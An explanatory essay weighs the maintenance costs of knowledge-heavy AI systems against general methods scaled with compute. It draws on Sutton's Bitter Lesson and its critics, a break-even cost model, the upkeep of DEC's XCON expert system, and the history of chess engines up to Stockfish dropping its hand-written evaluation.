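# The upkeep of sophisticated AI systems, and whether smarter algorithms beat simpler ones with more compute

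## The choice between cleverness and computing power

A team that wants better results from an AI system can refine its method, or keep a simple method and buy more computing power. Computing power has become cheaper for most of the history of computers, but a refined system often needs specialists to maintain it for as long as it runs, and their wages tend to rise. Its owner may also find it hard to shut down because customers or other programs have come to rely on it. Researchers have argued for decades over which approach is better, but they have mostly compared results and only occasionally maintenance costs.

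### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers usually count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a system achieves with a given amount of compute. For example, a training method that matches an older method's result with half the FLOP is twice as efficient.

Hand-built knowledge means rules, features or strategies about one subject that people write into a system, such as a list of phrases typical of junk mail or a table of how English words sound. A general method can be applied to many subjects and improves with more compute. The two main general methods are search, in which a program tries many moves or answers and keeps the best, and learning, in which it adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples or earn rewards.

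Upkeep is the work and money needed to keep a system correct and running after it is built. Technical debt is future upkeep that a team takes on by choosing a quick or tangled design now. As with a loan, the team gains time today and has to give it back later, whenever somebody needs to change the code.

People call a system "sophisticated" for several reasons, which have different consequences for upkeep. It may hold a lot of hand-built knowledge, which somebody has to keep up to date as the subject changes. For example, a filter's list of junk mail phrases has to change when junk mailers change their wording. Or the system may have many parts that affect one another. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred parts in 4,950, so the work of checking a change can grow much faster than the system does.

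The algorithm itself can also be clever, and this kind of sophistication may need almost no upkeep. A program that sorts a list by comparing every item with every other needs about 500 billion comparisons for a million items. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, repeatedly halves the list, then merges the pieces in sorted order, and needs about 20 million. The code fits on one page and contains no information about what is on the list, and nobody has had to update the idea since it was devised.

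### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, makes the best-known case for relying on compute. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. He criticizes building knowledge into AI systems by hand, but does not object to efficient algorithms as long as they are general.

Sutton's argument starts from the exponentially falling cost of a unit of computation. He cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one instance of this wider trend. Researchers nevertheless plan as if they would always have the computer they have now. On a fixed computer, adding knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program, so they add it. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project" far more compute becomes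 available.

The added knowledge helps at first, and Sutton grants that writing it is satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the knowledge can even hold back further progress. Teams that write rules have less time for search and learning, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. The rules also complicate the program, which makes it harder to use more compute. Sutton concedes that a team could pursue both approaches, but teams tend not to. The breakthrough then comes from researchers who took the opposing approach and scaled up search or learning.

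Chess is Sutton's first example. The board game Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers worked enormously hard to reduce the need for search by using human knowledge, but this proved useless or worse once others applied search and learning at scale. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed much more computation, and won. Computer vision programs once searched for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn from examples have since replaced them.

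Sutton concludes from these cases that even simple notions of space, objects or symmetry should be left out of AI systems, because the world is endlessly complex. He argues that researchers should build in only the methods a program needs to discover such things for itself.

Sutton's evidence is four histories, which he chose knowing how they had ended. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, similarly criticises most of the debate, on both sides, for proceeding "by assertion and isolated demonstration". A newer and more direct comparison favours Sutton. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning with two language models, one with 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with a trillion. The researchers had to design a special reward to get the smaller model to structure and check its answers. The larger model,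 nearly ten times the size, developed both behaviours without it. Whether designing the reward cost more than training and running the larger model is a separate question.

### Objections and replies

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional neural network, the kind of program behind deep learning's success in labelling images. People designed the front end of such a network to handle the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks estimates that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this from examples. Sutton cites the same networks as evidence for his own side, because convolution and a few related ideas are the only notions about vision they still contain. Both descriptions are accurate, but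 the two men disagree about whether a small amount of built-in structure that saves an enormous amount of computation is an exception to Sutton's argument.

Brooks extends the point to data. He cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, but the network had no reliable way to work out an object's real colour from the camera's pixels. Developers can collect and label more pictures, but then the people labelling them supply the knowledge.

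Later practice partly supports Brooks. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder thinks that Sutton's lesson is now reaching robotics, but he also describes how language-model developers went from scraping web text to curating it. Removing repeated passages, cookie notices and other rubbish from one large web archive cut it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes. People have to design such a clean-up, but the cleaned archive is useful for medicine, law and cookery, while rules written for one subject, such as a table of speech sounds, are useful only for that subject.

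Compute also costs money, and Brooks wanted researchers to judge a solution by its total cost. He warned in 2019 that only very large companies could pay to train many of the networks of the time. He noted that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Some computer architects were also reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. That slowdown has not appeared in the performance per dollar of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that this measure rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over.

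The worry about budgets has held up better. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) calls the bitter lesson "partly incorrect" because the growth in compute has come from rising spending on AI as well as falling prices. Recent figures support this. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. If chips improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year for the same money, larger budgets and longer training runs have to supply the remaining factor of more than 3. Sutton's conclusion can still hold, since a general method improves with compute whoever pays for it. But his reason for expecting compute to grow by itself is weaker, and an organisation with a flat budget gets only the growth that falling prices provide.

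Varoquaux and colleagues also dispute that every interesting problem needs a large model. On standard tests for tasks from medical imaging to text understanding, they find that performance tends to level off beyond a certain size. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. In one epilepsy study they cite, logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, predicted seizure outcomes as well as deep learning did. These findings weaken the case for large models more than they weaken Sutton's argument, because decision trees and logistic regression are also general learning methods and contain no rules written by doctors. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly, using the example of protein folding: as compute grows, builders will need to know less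 about proteins, but a system that works on proteins alone will keep an advantage.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen accepts much of Sutton's history but objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis. General methods might win in five years or in a hundred, and a team that has to deliver something sooner cannot plan on that. Nielsen argues that hybrids of expert knowledge and heavy computation often do best in the meantime. He also considers Sutton's choice of cases narrow. A pocket calculator runs on rules that people worked out, and better algorithms have done far more than faster chips to improve the factoring of large numbers into primes.

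Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in particle physics that are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build the relevant symmetries into the network. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies mainly to domains where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. *The Illusion of Replacement* summarises results from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who compared networks that predict the forces between atoms, some with symmetry built in and some without, and measured how each kind improved with scale. The symmetric networks kept their advantage as scale grew, although on Sutton's account it should have shrunk. This piece of hand-built knowledge is unusual, however, in that it needs no upkeep, because rotating a molecule never changes the physics it obeys.

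*Epistemic Compression* (2026) limits the lesson to stable settings with plentiful data. Where conditions shift, it argues, simple methods that encode expert knowledge outperform raw compute, because experts discard coincidental patterns before a model can depend on them. That may well be true when a system starts work, but changing conditions also make the experts' rules go out of date, so hand-built knowledge may be most valuable where it needs the most upkeep.

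### Sutton's doubt about language models

Many developers have used Sutton's essay to justify building ever larger language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from vast collections of human writing. Sutton is unsure that these models fit its lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they clearly use massive computation and improve with it, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as happened to the rule-writers' programs in his essay.

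This comes close to what Brooks had told Sutton six years earlier, that knowledge in the training data is still knowledge from people. Nobody writes grammar rules into a language model, and predicting the next word is a general method by any ordinary definition, but the text it learns from contains human knowledge. Later in the interview, Sutton took a different view. He said that the general methods, search and learning, had "just totally won", and he counted the surprising success of neural networks at language among the gratifying developments.

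Patel asked why developers could not begin with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that in every earlier case people could have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that this was because they became locked into relying on human knowledge. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuel. It will run out, he argued, but using it was not a dead end for a civilisation that moved on to something better.

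Sutton acted on his doubt in July 2026, when he left the start-up Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab and called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The lab wants an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, the figure Brooks had cited for the human brain when arguing against him. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with the two founders, Sutton estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has no working rival yet, and he told a conference that July that he could not immediately build the design he proposes, according to a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. In the 2025 interview, he described the lesson as an observation about 70 years of history that need not apply to the next 70.

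### A break-even example

Someone choosing a system now can treat Nielsen's complaint about "ultimately" as a calculation. In an invented example, a company can run either of two systems that do the same job equally well. The simple one uses $4 million of compute a year. The clever one uses only $1 million of compute but needs an extra $1 million a year in staff. At today's prices, the clever system saves the company $2 million a year.

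Suppose that compute prices halve every two years while wages and the amount of work stay the same. The clever system still needs only a quarter as much compute as the simple one, but this saves less money as prices fall. After *t* years the saving, in millions of dollars, is 3 × 2^(−*t*/2). It falls to $1 million, the cost of the extra staff, when 2^(*t*/2) = 3, which gives *t* = 2 log₂ 3, or about 3.2 years. After that the simple system is cheaper.

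By the break-even date, the clever system has saved about $2.6 million. If the company spent more than that on developing it, it never recovers the difference. If the company keeps running the system after that date, the total saving shrinks, reaching zero after about eight years. All of this assumes that the staff cost recurs. An algorithm like merge sort, which needs no extra staff, stays cheaper however far computing prices fall.

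Real prices fall less evenly. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, break-even would come after about 2.8 years, or roughly 2.2 to 3.6 given the uncertainty in that estimate. Prices may fall faster for a company that buys answers from a language-model provider. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of test performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The clever system keeps its full advantage while prices stand still, and prices can also rise. The hourly rent of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. 정 (2026), in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the increase to a shortage of newer chips.

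The result changes more drastically if the company's use of the system rises as compute gets cheaper. If each halving of the price raises use by 41 percent, the saving shrinks half as fast, and break-even moves from 3.2 years to 6.3. If each halving doubles use, the compute bill and the $3 million saving stay constant, so the company never reaches break-even. If use doubles every year, the saving grows. The table gives yearly costs in millions of dollars, assuming the extra staff cost stays at $1 million regardless of use.

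| Years from now | Simple, same use | Clever, same use | Simple, use doubles yearly | Clever, use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 32 | 9 |

An essay from Epoch AI gives reasons to expect AI as a whole to use more computing power. Better algorithms make larger training runs more worthwhile, and cheaper AI can take over work that companies used to pay people to do. The leading companies fit this pattern. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the developer Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

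The essay also gives reasons for caution about extending the pattern. Most energy studies find that efficiency lowers total consumption, because the extra demand it creates is too small to cancel the saving. As computers became cheaper, spending on them rose to about 1 percent of US output by 2000, but that share declined once most people who wanted a computer had one. An office with the same number of forms to process every year is already in that position, so the first two columns of costs apply to it.

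## XCON: a rule-based system whose rules changed by half each year

In January 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, began using a program called R1, later renamed XCON, to check its customers' orders. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies a large body of hand-built knowledge to one narrow task, and it became one of the best-known commercial successes of the approach that Sutton criticises. It also needed a permanent staff to keep its rules correct.

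### The task

Digital let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, while many other computer makers sold a few standard systems with limited options. A typical VAX-11/780, the first model R1 handled, had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, controllers and cables. Digital supported about 420 components for this model, and anyone configuring an order needed eight or more facts about each component in it. About a fifth of orders lacked something the computer needed.

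Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew the diagrams that technicians followed when they assembled the machine. Digital had tried and failed three times to automate this work with conventional programs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, partly blame the programming technology, which made the programs hard to understand and extend as developers learned more about the task. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then proposed a program made of separate rules. He wrote the first version in about three months of work, and Digital showed it to some 60 employees in April 1979.

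### How production rules work

R1 was a production system, which has three parts. The rules, or productions, are if-then statements. A working memory holds facts about the current order, such as which drives still need a controller. An interpreter finds every rule whose conditions match those facts, chooses one and "fires" it, or carries out its actions. These actions change the facts, so different rules match on the next cycle. The program stops when no rule matches.

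McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives a rule for disk drives with two ports. In slightly simplified English, it reads:

*If the current step is assigning devices, and a two-port disk drive has no controller, and two controllers of the right type are free, then connect the drive to both controllers and record that each one now supports one device.*

An average order took 1,056 rule firings, in a sequence that nobody wrote down because it depended on the order and on all the other rules. Suppose, hypothetically, that the program already had a simpler rule that connects any unassigned drive to any free controller. When a two-port drive comes up, both rules match. The interpreter chooses a rule that matches all the facts another rule does and more, so it fires the two-port rule. The drive then has its controllers, and the simpler rule no longer applies to it. A programmer who adds the two-port rule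 has therefore changed when the old rule fires, without editing it. The new rule also uses up two controllers, which may stop a third rule from firing later.

This arrangement let programmers add an exception without finding and rewriting the general case. McDermott reported that they added several major capabilities in 1980 with almost no change to existing rules. But a person reading one rule couldn't be certain when it would fire without knowing which other rules competed with it. 750 rules form about 281,000 pairs, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affected each other, because each rule belonged to a particular step of the task, but a maintainer still had to find the pairs that did interact.

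### Growth

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project, describes how the program acquired its knowledge. He showed its output to Digital's experts, who pointed out mistakes. He then corrected the rule at fault or split it in two, and usually learned several related facts in the same conversation. The number of rules tripled in five months. This surprised him because the first version could already configure simple orders. The special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

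Six experts then spent two months checking R1's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital put the program into regular use. Over the following years the number of rules rose about eightfold.

| Date | Rules (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, first demonstration | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979, before the formal test | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
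| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* |

The jump between the last two figures is suspiciously large, and the 1986 count was probably old when it appeared in print.

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 rules a day over 250 working days. A later account gives 40 to 50 percent; at 40 percent, the figure would be about 10 a day. If programmers changed some rules more than once, the number of edits was higher.

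### Savings and staff

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, gives the same figure and adds that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. A University of Auckland page attributes an estimate of about $40 million a year to Digital itself. Digital sold computers to AI developers and gained a reputation from XCON, so it had some reason to overestimate the savings.

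Savings of this kind are plausible. Customers paid only once their machines were working, and one missing part could delay payment. The technical editors also processed more orders and, according to Bobrow and colleagues, preferred the interesting problems left to them.

The best staffing figure is from 1980, when Digital set up a group of 12 to take over the program from Carnegie Mellon. It had a manager, three people collecting data about components, five maintaining and extending the rules, and three working out how the rest of the company should use the program. Bobrow and colleagues estimated that turning the prototype into the 1986 product took more than 50 person-years, or roughly eight people working full time for six years.

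At an assumed cost of $100,000 per person per year, the group of 12 cost $1.2 million a year and the 50 person-years cost $5 million. The program was larger by 1987, but the number of rule changes gives a rough idea of the work. If each of the 3,100 changes took one person a full day, including testing, Digital needed about 12 people for them. If each took a week, it needed 62, at a cost of $6.2 million a year, which is a quarter of the lower estimate of savings. Maintenance could have cost several times this much before it cancelled the benefit. Bobrow and colleagues likewise judged that the cost was "still high, but very worthwhile".

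Polit, who worked at Digital, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and stressed that it needed specially trained people. Programmers took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language the rules were written in. The group needed about a year, and much help from the university, before it could maintain the program. When Digital adopted a related system to help its sales staff, the XCON maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train others. Digital eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

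### Changing products and tangled rules

Digital would have had to do much of this work with any program. When it introduced a new disk drive, someone had to tell XCON what the drive needed, just as someone would have had to tell the technical editors. Bobrow and colleagues break down about 2,500 rules that Digital added after the prototype. About 35 percent, or 875 rules, dealt with new types of computer. Another 15 percent extended the task, for example to the layout of cables and cabinets. The other half refined what the program already did. These figures cover only added rules, and the yearly changes to existing rules may have divided differently.

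Users' demands also changed once they had the program. R1 automatically added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the output less useful, because the factory preferred to assemble what the customer had ordered and ask about the rest. McDermott and two colleagues changed the program to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without. The change took about 50 rules and less than a month's work.

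Some maintenance did not involve the rules. Between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Only about two fifths of these reports called for work on the rules, because a rule was wrong or, about as often, missing. The rest were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, mistakes in entering the order, and misunderstandings by the person reporting.

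The tangle of rules also added work. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in OPS5. A straight translation would have taken a few weeks, but the rewrite took four person-months because they also wanted to tidy up knowledge that had been added piecemeal. The new version could do more with about 500 rules than the old one could with 750. Some of the saving came from features of the language and from removing unnecessary tests, but about 150 rules disappeared because the team removed duplication, replaced several special rules with general ones and simplified the program's strategy. About a fifth of the rules had therefore been avoidable within the program's first year or so. McDermott expected that adding knowledge bit by bit would make the rules convoluted again, and that Digital would need to rewrite the program at least once more.

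The work of upkeep is the number of changes multiplied by the effort each one takes. Changes in Digital's products largely determined the number, while the tangle of rules made each change harder. By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues report that it was becoming harder and harder to change. Product changes alone do not explain that, since a steady stream of new parts should take about the same effort each year. The tangle probably also increased the number of changes, because when several rules contain the same fact about a part, changing the part means editing all of them. Systems that learn from data can become tangled in a similar way.

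Digital's sales policy also affected how many rules XCON needed. A company that sold only a few standard systems would have needed far fewer rules, and perhaps no XCON. The reported savings are measured against doing the same complicated job by hand.

### RIME and PROSE

Digital responded by developing a more structured rule language, RIME, and beginning another rewrite of XCON, called XCON-in-RIME. Its developers also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, since no one could keep up with all of it. Digital was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier it might be to maintain, so their study could not measure what it saved over years of use.

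The American telephone company AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, which configured telephone switching and transmission equipment. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes the system. PROSE kept its product knowledge in declarative form, as statements of what is true of a product, separate from the program that decided what to do next. For example, two kinds of circuit pack shared the seven slots in one type of shelf. The knowledge base included the constraint that the number of packs of the first kind could be at most seven minus the number of the second. If a customer wanted two of the second kind, the system worked out that at most five of the first would fit.

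One such statement can serve several purposes. At AT&T, sales staff used it to price orders, engineers used it to design them, and clerks used it to check parts lists that customers had drawn up on their own. AT&T wrote these statements in C-Classic, which also compared each description with the others and flagged many contradictions when developers loaded the knowledge base, before any order went through. XCON's rules mixed facts about parts with instructions about what to do at each step, which made such checks harder.

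Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as XCON's rules, 40 to 50 percent of which changed each year, so PROSE's developers still had to keep up. They found the timing especially awkward, because product changes followed the market and salespeople had little use for a configurator that could not handle a new feature. But the declarative design made each change easier. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, developers edited only the knowledge base, and the pricing, engineering and customer service tools all picked up the new information.

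Wright and colleagues developed PROSE themselves and give no figures for hours spent per change. PROSE was also only a few years old, and McDermott had been similarly pleased with how easily new rules could be added to R1 when it was that age. For that first product, the knowledge base made up only 15 percent of the code, and the rest was mostly conventional software that also needed upkeep.

### Why more compute was no substitute

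Faster computers could have replaced some of the work on XCON. In 1980 the average time to process an order rose from 2.5 minutes to about 15, because orders became more complex, the program began configuring some of them twice, and Digital moved it to a slower machine. Digital wanted it under two minutes. Charles Forgy, the main designer of the OPS languages, wrote a new interpreter in a faster programming language, and early tests suggested that it would cut the time to about 1.5 minutes on the same computer. The new version created extra work, because programmers then made changes in the old version and transferred them to the new one. By 1986 machines were cheaper and faster, and Bobrow and colleagues thought that with them Digital might not have needed the new version.

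The rules themselves were much harder to replace. A simpler program that relied on search would have faced an enormous number of possible arrangements of parts. McDermott calculated that after any given rule had fired, an average of three could fire next. A typical order took about 800 steps, and with three choices at each step, the number of possible paths has more than 380 digits. Many of those paths end in the same arrangement, so the real problem was smaller. But with three choices at every step, a computer twice as fast can search only about 0.6 of a step further ahead in the same time. R1 avoided almost all of this search because its rules nearly always identified an acceptable next step.

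Search would also have needed a way to recognise a working arrangement, and much of the knowledge required for that was not in any computer. Digital had no single source for the properties of its components, and collecting them took about three person-months. The experts could explain many of the constraints only when they saw R1 break them. Research laboratories did have programs that reasoned from general principles about how devices worked, but people still had to write those principles down, and Bobrow and colleagues judged the programs too slow for most practical problems.

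A program that learned from examples might have avoided some of this rule-writing, but in 1981 McDermott referred to "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Reliable examples also took a lot of expert time to produce. In the formal test, six experts had spent an hour or more on each order. Past orders would also have contained no examples of parts Digital had just introduced.

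## Chess engines: expert knowledge, search and learned evaluation

The rules of chess do not change, so knowledge of the game does not go out of date as XCON's facts about disk drives did. Two chess programs, or engines, can also play each other thousands of times overnight, so developers can measure tiny improvements. Chess therefore allows unusually good measurements of how much hand-built knowledge and computing power each contribute. In 2023 the strongest engine's developers deleted about a quarter of its code, the part that contained most of its expert knowledge, and measured the effect.

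### How an engine works

An engine has an evaluation, which scores a position, and a search, which looks ahead through possible moves for positions to score. A traditional evaluation is a long sum of features that people chose. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values in hundredths of a pawn: 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, about 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen. The engine then adds or subtracts points for features such as isolated pawns or an exposed king.

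The search assumes that each side will pick its best move. Suppose the engine is playing White and has found a move that guarantees a score of at least +30. It then tries a second move and finds that Black has a reply leading to −100. It can drop the second move without checking Black's other replies, because Black would choose one of them only if it were even worse for White. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without changing the result.

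A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so looking 12 half-moves ahead (six by each side) means examining about 3 billion billion positions. At its best, alpha-beta pruning cuts the effective number of choices to about six per half-move, leaving roughly 2 billion positions. Each further half-move still multiplies the work by six, so doubling the computer's speed lets the engine search only about 0.4 of a half-move deeper.

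Chess organisations measure strength on the Elo scale, where only the difference between two players' ratings affects their expected scores. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The expected score is 76 percent for a lead of 200 points, 64 percent for 100 and 50.3 percent for 2. Garry Kasparov's rating peaked at 2,851 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2,882. The best engines are now rated far above 3,000, but their ratings come mostly from games against other engines, so comparisons with people are approximate.

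### From selective programs to Deep Blue

Early computers were too slow to examine every move. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 considered only the seven most promising moves in each position, which it picked using rules drawn from human play. To look four half-moves ahead, it had to score 2,401 positions instead of about 1.5 million. But if the rules left out the best move, the search could never find it. In 1973 a team at Northwestern University had its program examine every move instead. As computers became faster, other leading programs did the same.

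IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, is the most famous product of this approach. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that he built an earlier machine partly to see what a thousandfold increase in speed would do. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the 1997 machine had 480 special chess chips and searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves. The designers accepted a uniform depth about two half-moves shallower than it could have been so that the machine could follow forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further, sometimes to 40 half-moves.

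Deep Blue also had a great deal of hand-built knowledge, with an evaluation that recognised about 8,000 features. For a rook, for example, it considered whether an enemy pawn stood on the same file and whether enemy pieces guarded the far end. After losing to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent "the vast majority of our time" on the evaluation. They added features to fix weaknesses exposed in those games and in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They left the code that divided the search among processors largely unchanged, although they estimated its efficiency at only 8 to 12 percent. They also more than doubled the number of chips before the rematch, so the improved result doesn't show whether knowledge or speed mattered more.

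Because Deep Blue's evaluation was built into a chip, extra features did not slow the machine down, but nobody could add one after the chip was made. The team had already met this problem with Deep Thought 2, whose chips did not account for how often endings with bishops on opposite colours are drawn. A software patch fixed the omission but slowed the whole system and caused errors where the software and hardware searches met. Campbell and colleagues call such patches "painful and problematic". Designing the first version of Deep Blue's chip took three years. IBM retired the machine after the 1997 match, so the team never had to keep its evaluation up to date.

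### AlphaZero

Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play without human games or a hand-written evaluation. It started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random settings (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For any position, the network estimates how promising each move is and what the result of the game will be. A search uses these estimates to choose which lines to explore, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network to bring its move estimates closer to the search's choices and its predicted results closer to the actual ones. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

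AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, the engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, after four hours of training. Those four hours used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, or about 20,000 chip-hours. The full run was a little over twice as long. The trained program won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo. The match conditions put Stockfish at a disadvantage, because it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed and the fixed minute per move prevented it from spending longer on difficult positions.

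AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero did not necessarily use less compute. It ran each position through a large network on four TPUs, while Stockfish used 64 threads on ordinary processors. AlphaZero's strength improved faster than Stockfish's when both had more time per move. The same method, with almost the same settings, also beat leading programs at Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong.

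### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish is free software that volunteers write and test. In August 2020 they added a neural network for evaluating positions, small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and kept the engine's alpha-beta search. Programmers of shogi engines had invented this kind of network, called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Most moves affect only one or two pieces, so the engine can reuse much of its calculation from the previous position.

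Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that scoring positions with a neural network gained about 93 Elo over 60,000 games at a fast time limit, and 89 over 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads. The network took longer to score a position than the old formula did. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of its development, the engine became stronger even though its search speed fell by about half. The network's more accurate scoring more than made up for the slower search.

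### Deleting the hand-written evaluation

For three years Stockfish contained both its hand-written evaluation and the network. The developers froze the hand-written one and kept improving the network. By January 2024 the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker, according to Stockfish's documentation, which *SF wiki exploration* reproduces. At that difference the stronger side scores 81 percent of the points.

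The developers deleted the old evaluation in July 2023. They explained in the commit message, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, that they had hoped the old code would supply useful inputs for the network or the search, but this "did not materialize". They still considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind. But it made up about 25 percent of Stockfish's code, and they saw little need to keep maintaining it or working on combining it with the network.

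By then the engine used the old evaluation only in positions where one side was far ahead in material, because it was faster and accuracy mattered less there. The developers tested removing it in three runs of 100,000 games each, and Stockfish lost 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo. These losses are much smaller than the 250 Elo Stockfish would lose if it used only the old evaluation, because the engine already relied on the network for almost everything.

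Unlike XCON's rules, Stockfish's frozen evaluation did not go out of date, but developers still had to keep it working when they changed the code around it, and they kept looking for better ways to use it. Nobody reported how many hours this took, so the only evidence of how much work its removal saved is the developers' judgement, although the loss in playing strength was measured precisely.

Some users objected in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. One complained that the network is a black box, and that it makes the engine stronger but its play less stylish. Another reported that Stockfish 16 with its network switched off still ranked among the top 14 or 15 engines. People who preferred the old evaluation could keep using Stockfish 16, because a copy on their own computer would still work after the developers moved to a newer version.

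### The simplification rule

Stockfish has a formal procedure for removing code. Its contributor guide, *Creating my first test*, defines a simplification as a change that makes the code and its algorithms clearer. This usually means fewer lines of code or processor instructions, but shorter code can also be more obscure. Contributors should avoid changes that add ten or more lines where possible, and a change that adds significant complexity must show a large benefit.

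Volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, first in fast games and then in slower ones. A statistical method called a sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses about the change's effect and stops as soon as the results favour one strongly enough. The effect is measured in points from a version of Elo that adjusts for draws. In the removal tests, one ordinary Elo point was worth about two of these. For a new feature, the hypotheses are gains of 0 and 2 points in fast games, and of 0.5 and 2.5 in slower ones. For a simplification, they are a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25 at both speeds, as Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists them.

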